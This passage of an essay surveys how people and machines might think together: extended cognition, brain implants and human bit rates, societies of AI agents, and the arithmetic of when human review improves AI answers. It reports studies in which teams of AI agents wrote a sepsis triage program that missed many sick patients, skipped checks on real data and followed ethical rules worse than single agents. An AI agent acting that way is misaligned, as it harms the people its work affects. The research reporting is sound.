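In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argued that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools, and compared fears about AI with Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory. He cited a study which found that Go players' moves became more original after superhuman programs appeared, and that the players did more than copy the programs. But he also thought people would have to learn when to trust AI. Because AI makes mistakes, Otto's automatic trust is a poor model for using it.

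Now suppose the lawyer gives an AI agent the whole contract at nine in the morning and returns at five. During the day she doesn't consult it, can't easily use what it has found so far, and has nothing yet to trust. In the systems Clark and Chalmers describe, removing the outside part lowers performance, as removing part of the brain would. Here, removing the lawyer until five would not change the agent's work.

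The lawyer and the agent are more like two colleagues. Clark and Chalmers do allow that one person can hold some of another's beliefs, as in an unusually interdependent couple, or when a waiter remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. If the lawyer came to rely on the agent's notes as Otto relies on his notebook, the notes might become part of her mind, but the agent would still have done the day of reasoning that produced them.

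### Part of the system but hardly needed

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about all these cases, a person can be part of a thinker and add almost nothing to it. Satellite receivers now do most of the work that Hutchins observed. An officer who reads the ship's position off a screen is still part of a system that navigates, but the position would be just as accurate if the officer looked away.

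*Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that the living organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" of extended thinking. The word "currently" implies that this could change, and the paper also proposes the reverse arrangement, "human-extended machine cognition", in which a machine is at the centre and draws on people. Licklider had warned of something similar when he wrote of humanly extended machines.

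*Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* presents the idea of a person and a machine forming one thinker as promising, because the two may have different strengths. Such a system might depend on a doctor's judgement about a rare disease, or it might need a person only to type in a security code. The person is part of the system in both cases, but how much they matter depends on how much worse the system would do without them, whether or not the two count as one mind.

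The thesis could still affect how people ought to treat one another. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, taking away a chatbot that someone thinks with might be more serious than cancelling a subscription, even if the chatbot did nearly all the work.

### Moving the machine into the brain

Physical merger would put at least part of the machine inside the head. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045 and people would pass through it by merging with machines. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) describes a way this might happen. In the 2030s, microscopic robots would enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, its outer layer, to computers in the cloud. Those computers would work like extra cortex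 and expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Vinge feared that machines would end the human era, but Kurzweil expected people to keep up with them by becoming mostly machine.

Kurzweil had also helped to describe a looser union that needs no surgery. He wrote *The Society of Intelligent Veillance* (2013) with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, and Steve Mann, who had been building and wearing computers for decades. The paper uses Mann's term "humanistic intelligence" for intelligence that arises when a person is in a computer's feedback loop and the two are inseparably intertwined. Glasses with a camera and a display could be enough. Mann also wanted the wearer to be able to observe what the computer was doing and take control at any time, which would exclude the lawyer's agent.

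Clark and Chalmers's reasoning implies that a person and a machine can form one thinker without surgery. They imagine a woman called Lucy whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She still believes the museum is on 53rd Street, as long as she can get the address when she needs it. The case for an implant therefore has to be that it would help people think or act better.

For now, implants are experimental medical devices, mostly for people with severe paralysis. In *The Merge*, Vance writes about Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. A robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Arbaugh used to control a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth, and he can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. The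 implant reads signals about intended movements, and software turns them into commands for an ordinary computer, so Vance goes too far in describing AI as "fused right into" Arbaugh's brain.

Three companies have tested brain implants in people, but none of these devices adds to anyone's intelligence. Neuralink announced in November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's earlier work. Two months before Neuralink's announcement, its rival Paradromics (2026) had announced that a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease had used the Paradromics implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone, choosing her own words. A third company's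 implant, made by Cortec, supported a patient's recovery from a stroke and let the patient control a computer, according to Alexander in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*.

### Ten bits a second

Musk hopes later ones will. The Chinese financial news site 每经网, in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), reported him saying in September that people communicate at about 100 bits a second at best, while computers exchange trillions. He said even a friendly AI would find talking to a person like a person talking to a tree. He argued that faster human communication would better align people and machines.

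The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, think that the brain itself is slow. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An advanced typist writes 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces

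2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

Slow fingers don't seem to explain this figure. In one record-breaking performance, a competitor inspected a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits during the inspection, or about 11.8 bits a second, before he had to carry out the solution. Solving the cube took only slightly longer than inspecting it. If his hands were the main obstacle, solving it should have taken much longer.

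| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Writing with a brain implant by imagining handwriting | 1.5 |
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

"Ten bits" is therefore a rough average. Several everyday abilities are three to five times faster, and Musk's figure of 100 is only about double the highest rate in the table. He and Zheng and Meister mostly agree that people are slow, but disagree about why. Zheng and Meister note that the eye's light-sensitive cells can take in more than a billion bits a second, about 100 million times what a person acts on. They think Musk is under an illusion when he believes he has a rich inner life that a faster connection could express. In their view, people feel as if they could think about a thousand things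 at once because they could think any one of them in the next second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would exchange about 10 bits a second with a computer through his electrodes, a rate he could achieve with a telephone.

The measure counts only differences that matter to the task, so a typist who hits a key harder conveys no extra information, and it can't be applied to dreaming or dancing. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that existing estimates of the human rate come from people acting through their natural bodies. These estimates can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour. Jiang leaves open whether such a stream exists, but he doubts that it could be thousands of times faster, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain pace. Brain volume has grown several thousandfold during mammalian evolution,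 while the main brain rhythms have hardly changed.

### Would a faster link help?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that healthy people would gain little from brain implants. Surgery brings risks such as infection and bleeding, and people can get most of the same benefits from a computer outside the body, which is also easier to upgrade. The eyes already deliver information faster than the brain can make sense of it. A person also couldn't download a book's contents straight into the brain, because each brain stores ideas in its own way and something would have to translate the book into that form, which reading already does.

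Suppose an agent has spent the day writing a 100,000-word report. An implant might deliver the text instantly, but at the reading speeds in the table the lawyer would still need three to five hours to read it. Writing has a similar limit. If she spends 50 minutes of every hour thinking and 10 minutes typing, a perfect link would save her only the 10 minutes, making her 1.2 times as fast.

Matt Angle, who works at Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in fast links, accepts that people make decisions slowly. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he argues that a device still needs a detailed recording of the brain to find out what someone has decided. Similarly, a speed camera must take a sharp picture of a car even though the police need only the few characters on its number plate. This is a good reason to give patients more electrodes.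 The handwriting implant in the table transmits 1.5 bits a second, and a speech implant that Zheng and Meister cite reached 62 words a minute, about half the typist's speed. Both implants could become faster before reaching any limit in the brain.

Angle also argues that people want more from their bodies than to have their decisions carried out. He imagines a fairground game where the player shoots a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a decision worth one bit. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw the ball, but would miss the effort, the feel of the ball and most of the fun. Even a crude description of posture, with 14 joints in 10 possible positions each and 10 updates a second, takes about 465 bits a second. Zheng and Meister had recommended voice commands and spoken descriptions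 for many disabled people as simpler than surgery. Angle agrees that these are useful but thinks people who have lost their sight or movement may reasonably want to see and move again.

Implants have a use in medicine, and perhaps in entertainment, but that gives no reason to think they would let people keep pace with machines. Jiang expects large gains at first, as devices bypass damaged nerves, and then smaller ones as users' own choices limit how fast they can communicate. A sensitive implant might pick up a word that the user was only reading silently, or had decided not to say, so the user has to confirm that they meant to say it. Software can speed up communication by guessing what someone wants and asking for confirmation less often. But the more it sends without asking, the less clear it is that the person said it, which is the same problem the lawyer had with her chatbot.

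Kurzweil could answer that he wants much more than a faster link. In his plan, the outside computers would think for themselves and pass only their conclusions to the slow, conscious part of the brain, as the unconscious parts do now. A limit of 10 bits a second would not prevent that, and under the parity principle the computers might well count as part of the person. But they would then work much as the lawyer's agent does, and the biological brain might contribute as little to the result as the lawyer does between nine and five.

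## Could intelligence grow as a society of people and machines?

Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow the way a city does. The growth would start with eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. Such a mixed society doesn't require brain surgery or a single machine that outthinks everyone.

### Primates, scribes and language models

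The essay first claims that human intelligence already belongs to groups. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the whole economy, so Evans and colleagues call the accounting system more intelligent than the scribe. They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation rather than from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let each generation start from what the last one knew, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet". Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could.

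Large language models continue the series, because they learn from the record of people communicating. The next leap in intelligence should therefore also be social, with groups that mix people and AI agents. One person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, and each of us might join and leave several such groups in a day.

The essay's claim about primates is too strong. Drawing on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, it says their intelligence rose with group size and "not habitat difficulty". But *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 analyses and linked social life to the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, and diet to relative brain size. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) also concluded that both matter. The essay's steps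 about language and writing don't depend on the claim about primates.

A bigger problem is that the argument infers the future from a past in which people could not enlarge or copy their brains, so better organisation was their only quick way to become more capable. Engineers can enlarge and copy machines as well as organise them better. Good's self-improving loop would also work if a thousand agents designed the next generation together. Evans and colleagues worry that fear of a single giant mind leads to policies against something that may never exist, but a large group of machines could leave people behind just as easily.

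Two earlier writers had proposed similar alternatives to the singularity. In *Why we don't need to fear intelligent robots* (2015), Ken Goldberg, an engineer at Berkeley, told people to forget the singularity and think about "multiplicity", in which diverse groups of people work with diverse groups of machines. His main example, in *Multiplicity has More Potential Than Singularity*, is Google's search engine, which depends on people to create web pages, link them and click on results. In *Resisting Reduction* (2017), Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab called the singularity a religion and wanted designers to think about "extended intelligence", the whole system of people and machines. He noted that growth in nature usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. That is a fair warning about extrapolation, but the curve could flatten far above the human level.

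### A debate inside one machine

The essay's main experimental evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models and four ordinary ones. Another AI system then counted the conversational features in each chain of thought, such as a question followed by its answer or an objection to an earlier step.

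The reasoning models did this much more often. After allowing for the length of the text, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to ask and answer its own questions repeatedly. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted its reasoning with the objection that a molecule was not benzene. DeepSeek-V3 made no corrections and settled on "a reasonable estimate", which was wrong.

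To test whether conversation causes better reasoning, Kim and colleagues changed the internal activity of a smaller model while it worked on 1,024 number puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model had to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers strengthened a pattern of activity that appears with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". This raised the share of correct answers from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent and made the model check its results more often. Suppressing the pattern lowered the share to 23.8 per cent. Conversational patterns picked at random raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than random patterns of other kinds, so most of the gain seems specific to the surprise pattern.

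In another experiment, they trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and it began to question and contradict itself without being rewarded for doing so. They also trained some models on 500 worked examples first. After 40 steps of more training, a model given the examples as dialogues got about 38 per cent right, against 28 per cent for one given the same problems solved in a single voice. A model given no examples eventually caught up. In a second family of models, the advantage of dialogue grew to 40 per cent against 18 per cent by step 150.

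This is decent evidence that models reason better when they argue with themselves, although the training runs used small models and mostly simple puzzles. The evidence for a "society" is weaker, because an AI judge decided how many voices each text contained and gave them personalities. The judge separated the speakers well in transcripts of real debates, but those debates were known to have several speakers. The model also barely improved at reconciling competing views during training. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text comes from a simulated group or from one mind simulating a discussion.

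This matters a great deal to the essay's argument because, if one machine can hold the whole debate by itself, the finding supports a singularity with a single mind just as well as one with many. Also, no person took part in any of these debates.

### Nine agents and a hospital budget

Experiments on groups of separate agents are a more direct test. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The groups were better at achieving business goals and worse at following ethical rules.

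Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27:

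(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The budget would pay for treating only 14. The agents therefore had to choose between money and lives.

How a model behaves alone is a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave. A single agent mostly chose to save lives, but a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, often did not. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the pattern reversed, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

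Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency to someone else. Each programmer kept to its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing sick patients, or fix it once they noticed. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

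Group chats, mutual review, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently. One of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also judged the transcripts.

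Those agents at least shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people, which is closer to the society in the essay. Across 77 scenarios, it compared a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator that served everyone. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, patients' agents competed for appointments at a fully booked clinic.

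The results below are for Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested. The budget and software release figures are percentages of the best possible result. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time while the patient they displaced was rebooked.

| Task | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | Better than one agent for everyone with 4 or 8 users, but not reliably with 16 |
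| Fixing software before a release | 92 | 81 | 97 |
| Booking urgent clinic patients | 84 | 71 | 95 |

Larger teams often did less work. When the budget teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Communication could also make results worse. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message one another. In a fourth environment, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, agents often placed the order before reading another user's request. A rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers simply reran them.

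The changes in the last column differed by task. The budget team got a leader that ranked jobs by value, the software team learned the release manager's priorities, and the clinic's agents got stricter booking instructions. Paliskara and colleagues warn that groups that form by themselves may have no leader and no such rules.

Both studies support the essay's advice to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents. They give less support to the idea that intelligence grows naturally as more agents are added, since one agent with all the information usually beat an unorganised group. They also don't show that a group needs a person to organise it, because the budget team's leader and the safety lead were both AI agents.

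### Machines that audit machines

Evans and colleagues propose organising agents through institutions in which AI systems with different values check one another. Companies now shape models' behaviour partly by having people rate their answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They argue that this cannot work for billions of agents. Under their proposal, a labour department's AI might look for discrimination in a company's hiring software, and a court's AI might test whether a government risk assessment meets constitutional standards. Without such institutions, they warn, financial regulators will have to rely on business graduates with Excel spreadsheets to deal with AI trading systems.

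The failure of mutual review in the sepsis task is weak evidence against this plan, because the reviewers were copies of the model that had written the program. The essay proposes auditors with their own values and an official role, more like the safety lead. Such auditors could still share a weakness found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, where agents tended to average the views of experts and non-experts, especially in larger teams. This compromise made the teams harder for a hostile agent to mislead, but it also reduced the influence of the member who knew best.

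The essay states that "humans remain in the loop", but in these examples AI systems do the auditing. It cites the American founders' principle that power must check power, which is a reason to have several centres of power but not for any of them to be human. People might gradually lose influence over such a system even if every AI in it had another AI monitoring it.

### Members or founders?

Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion to be non-biological. A trillion agents would mean about 125 for every person. People could still be important when outnumbered, just as a country needs its few judges. But they might matter only as founders, who wrote the text that models learned from and built the first agents. To remain necessary, people must keep supplying something the society would work worse without.

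*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. These agents could form fully automated firms, as people form corporations. Such a society would be as plural as the one in the essay, but it could exist without any human members.

People might still be needed because they know different things from machines and make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* analysed more than 2,000 written medical cases and found that groups combining physicians with language models made better diagnoses than groups of only physicians or only models. This is the best evidence here for including people, but it applies to the models in the study, and physicians might add less to groups with better models.

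AI groups may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had models re-enact human discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over. The simulated groups agreed more than the real ones. When the researchers reworded the puzzle so that models couldn't rely on a memorised answer, the groups that agreed almost completely were mostly wrong. Including a few people who don't readily change their minds might help such a group.

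But designers may be able to get some variety without people. Some researchers have called language models an "artificial hivemind" because they give similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question, and that different prompts reliably produce more varied answers. The paper leaves open whether the hivemind is real.

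AI agents can sometimes coordinate better when each is given a different random number. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests to complete eight jobs. With one model, groups completed 6 jobs on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent saw a different number in its instructions, but only 5.12 when all nine saw the same number. Different numbers can stop agents from all making the same choice, but they can't supply a fact that none of the agents knows, such as what a patient said in the consulting room.

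What people want is a fact of this kind, and Goldberg's search engine depends on it. Google learns from each click which result somebody found useful. In *Worse Together*, too, the users' requests determined what counted as success. A society that serves people will need to hear from them for as long as their wishes change, though agents may learn to predict those wishes and ask less often. This makes people necessary as customers, but customers don't need to know how the work is done or have any say in it.

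People and machines might become more closely tied than members of a society are. The essay likens the coming change to the major transitions in evolution, in which separate organisms became parts of a new one. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and AI could make such a transition if children inherited the interactions with AI that affect survival and reproduction. For example, parents could copy the algorithms from their own devices to their child's. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, replies that such a combination might count as one organism but still need further organisation to count as one mind. AI agents today can copy themselves without anyone having a child, so unless that changed, AI could spread without its human partners.

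People can also make themselves necessary by passing laws that reserve certain roles for humans. A court could require a human jury even if an AI jury reached better verdicts. Such rules can keep people necessary even if machines are more intelligent, but only if people keep the rules when a rival court, company or country works faster without them. And if the jurors can't follow the evidence and simply adopt the AI's recommendation, they have no effective control over the verdict, even though the law requires them to be there.

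## When can a person and a machine together beat the machine alone?

A juror who always adopts the AI's verdict can't improve on it. To do better than the machine, a person has to overrule it sometimes and be right often enough when they do. For yes-or-no questions, a table shows how often they need to be right.

### Rescuing and spoiling answers

Suppose a machine answers 95 per cent of questions correctly, a person answers 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. The person is then as accurate on the questions the machine gets wrong as on the others. Multiplying the percentages gives the share of questions that both, only the machine, only the person or neither would answer correctly.

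| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 76% | 19% |
| Machine wrong | 4% | 1% |

If the pair keeps every answer that both give, only the disagreements matter. The person could rescue a wrong answer on 4 per cent of the questions and spoil a right one on 19 per cent. If the person overrules the machine in a share h of the first group and a share f of the second, the pair's accuracy is

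0.95 + 0.04h − 0.19f

The pair beats the machine only if 0.04h is greater than 0.19f, which means that h/f must exceed 4.75. When the two disagree, the person has to be almost five times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the person overrules half of the wrong answers and a fifth of the right ones in these disagreements, the pair's accuracy is 93.2 per cent. That is far better than the person alone but worse than the machine, so it is augmentation without synergy. If the person overrules only a tenth of the right answers, the pair reaches 95.1 per cent and beats the machine.

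The figure 4.75 is the machine's odds of being right (95 to 5, or 19) divided by the person's (80 to 20, or 4). As the machine improves, the required ratio rises and the possible gain shrinks.

| Machine's accuracy | Person could rescue | Person could spoil | h/f must exceed | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 1 | 16 points |
| 90% | 8% | 18% | 2.25 | 8 points |
| 95% | 4% | 19% | 4.75 | 4 points |
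| 99% | 0.8% | 19.8% | 24.75 | 0.8 points |
| 99.9% | 0.08% | 19.98% | 249.75 | 0.08 points |

If a machine is right 99 per cent of the time, a person who corrects all its mistakes but also changes one in twenty of its right answers to wrong ones will make the pair less accurate than the machine alone.

These figures treat all errors as equally bad. If each error the person catches would have done ten times as much harm as each one they introduce, the required ratio for the 95 per cent machine falls from 4.75 to 0.475, and even a clumsy reviewer is worth having. This could apply to the rare but serious events that Licklider wanted people to handle.

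### Knowing when to overrule

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general version of this condition that doesn't require the person's and the machine's errors to be independent. If the pair always keeps an answer that both gave, it beats the machine only when the person corrects more answers than they spoil by overruling the machine. The pair beats the person only when the machine's corrections also fix more answers than they spoil.

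They applied this to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The studies' counts are detailed enough to calculate h, how often clinicians kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong, and f, how often they kept it when the AI was right.

| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | h/f needed to beat the AI | h/f achieved | Pair |
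|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 1.27 | 1.08 | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 2.08 | 1.45 | 66% |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 2.11 | 1.34 | 78% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 1.35 | 1.29 | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 0.94 | 4.70 | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 0.82 | 1.17 | 84% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 0.72 | 2.74 | 80% |

In all four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the pair did worse than the AI. The pair beat the AI in the other three, where the clinicians were already slightly more accurate than it was. The heart study shows that clinicians couldn't reliably tell when to overrule the AI. They kept 86 per cent of their right answers when the AI was mistaken, but they also kept 59 per cent of their wrong answers when it was right. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so the figures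 are better evidence of how clinicians treat advice than of what medical AI can do.

In the X-ray study, clinicians also changed some answers that they and the AI had agreed on. They corrected 10 of the 14 errors they shared with the AI, but changed 16 shared correct answers to wrong ones. The gain therefore came from cases where the clinicians and the AI had disagreed.

Following whoever is more confident, the person or the machine, can be less accurate than relying on the worse of the two alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that any fixed rule for turning their stated probabilities into a yes or a no will sometimes have this problem, unless it almost always defers to the same party. The paper assumes that both parties are well calibrated, so that answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time.

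For example, suppose that a machine is always 70 per cent confident, while a person is 80 per cent confident on half the questions and 60 per cent confident on the rest. Both are right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the machine is right every time on the first half and only 40 per cent of the time on the second. Following whichever is more confident means using the person's answers on the first half (80 per cent right) and the machine's on the second (40 per cent right). The pair is then right only 60 per cent of the time, although both are as accurate as their confidence implies, because neither has information about where the other is weak.

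Peng and colleagues found one arrangement with a guarantee, in which one party steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors, which keeps f close to zero. Campagner and colleagues call such errors "broken leg" cases, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it.

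Knowing which kinds of question the machine most often gets wrong would also help. Suppose the machine with 95 per cent accuracy makes most of its errors on an identifiable tenth of the questions, where its accuracy is only 60 per cent. Letting the person answer that tenth would raise the pair's accuracy to 97 per cent.

Finding that tenth is difficult in practice. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items from tests of skills such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI agents. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of the items, and the reverse was true on 15.5 per cent, so h/f needed to exceed only about 1.2 for the pair to beat Sonnet alone. Someone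 who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 78 per cent.

The researchers then tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings, with several rules for choosing between the answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the pair averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone. Confidence was too weak a guide, even though, given one right answer and one wrong one, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement among the three people was a weaker guide still, at 64 per cent. Shi and colleagues had also chosen tests that AI found hard, so tasks that AI does well should leave even fewer errors for people to correct.

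### When people and machines make the same mistakes

The first table assumed independent errors. Error correlation measures how far the person and the machine go wrong on the same questions. It is 0 when their errors are independent, positive when they tend to fail together and negative when one tends to be right where the other is wrong. If the person's error rate is p, the machine's is m and the correlation is ρ, both are wrong on a share of the questions equal to

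pm + ρ√(p(1 − p)m(1 − m))

For the 80 per cent person and the 95 per cent machine, this gives the following results.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Person could rescue | Person could spoil | h/f must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 (the lowest possible) | 0% | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 19% | 4.75 |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 7.6 |
| 0.4 | 4.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 30 |
| 0.46 (the highest possible) | 5% | 0% | 15% | No gain possible |

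Neither party has become any less accurate, but at a correlation of 0.4 almost nothing is left for the person to rescue.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derived a related limit for rules that combine two answers using the confidence behind each. In their model, no such rule can beat the better party once the correlation between the two passes a certain point. The two then disagree mostly when both are close to guessing, so comparing their confidence doesn't help decide which to believe. The paper's simple formula for that point works only when both parties do little better than chance, so it doesn't apply to a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time.

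Measured correlations between human and AI errors vary widely. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of specially trained language models with the majority view of 48 experts on 89 research pitches in management. Both sides were right on 24 pitches, only the AI on 32, only the experts on 13 and neither on 20. These counts give a correlation of about 0.03, so the errors were close to independent. For the pair to beat the AI alone, the experts would still have to be about 2.5 times as likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong as when it was right, among the pitches that only one side got right.

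Two machines also seem to make more similar errors than a person and a machine do, which is a good reason to consult a person rather than a second AI. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation was 0.41 between people and a model but 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs of the sort used in legal disputes from AI-generated ones. The four models' errors correlated strongly with one another but were largely uncorrelated with people's.

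The photograph results also suggest a rule for disagreements between people and the models. The models never labelled a real photograph fake, so there is no reason to overrule them when they label one fake. But they caught only about 6 per cent of the fakes from the hardest image generator, so a person who suspects an image they labelled real might be worth listening to, although people did no better than chance on that generator's images.

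AI help can make people's errors more like the machine's. Shi and colleagues gave some people three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. Human accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. Average human accuracy hardly changed, even though people made far fewer useful corrections. A second method, in which Gemini split each task into parts and filled in the ones it was sure of, had a similar effect. The comparison doesn't isolate the effects of assistance, partly because the models could search the web on two of the tests when working alone, but not when assisting people. Still, it suggests that reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

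### Counting the same evidence twice

By sharing evidence as well as answers, a person and a machine can correct an error that each would have made alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of the patients who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. After one flag, the chance that the patient is ill is only 6.5 per cent, because healthy patients are far more common. After two independent flags, it is 83.1 per cent. Either one alone might leave the patient untreated, but their combined evidence would give them good reason to treat.

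Combining a doctor's flag with an AI's works only if the two rest on different evidence. If both reacted to the same shadow on the same scan, the second flag adds little. People often treat such agreement as fresh confirmation, a mistake called correlation neglect.

Suppose a surveyor and a program value a house worth £300,000. The surveyor has one clue pointing to £300,000 and a misleading one pointing to £360,000, and averages them to get £330,000. The program has the same misleading clue and a different one pointing to £300,000, so its estimate is also £330,000. The surveyor takes this as confirmation and doesn't change the estimate. Averaging the three separate clues would have given £320,000, but the surveyor has counted the misleading one twice.

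In the model, the person and the AI each see some of a large pool of such clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let a be the amount of evidence the AI has, measured so that the person's own evidence counts as 1, and suppose that what everyone knew beforehand also counts as 1. The expected squared errors are then

Person alone: 1/2

AI alone: 1/(1 + a)

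Person who uses the AI but neglects the overlap: 1/(2 + a) + 2λa/(2 + a)²

The last term is the penalty for overlap and double-counting. Which arrangement has the smallest error depends on both λ and a.

| Overlap (λ) | Person alone is best | Pair is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
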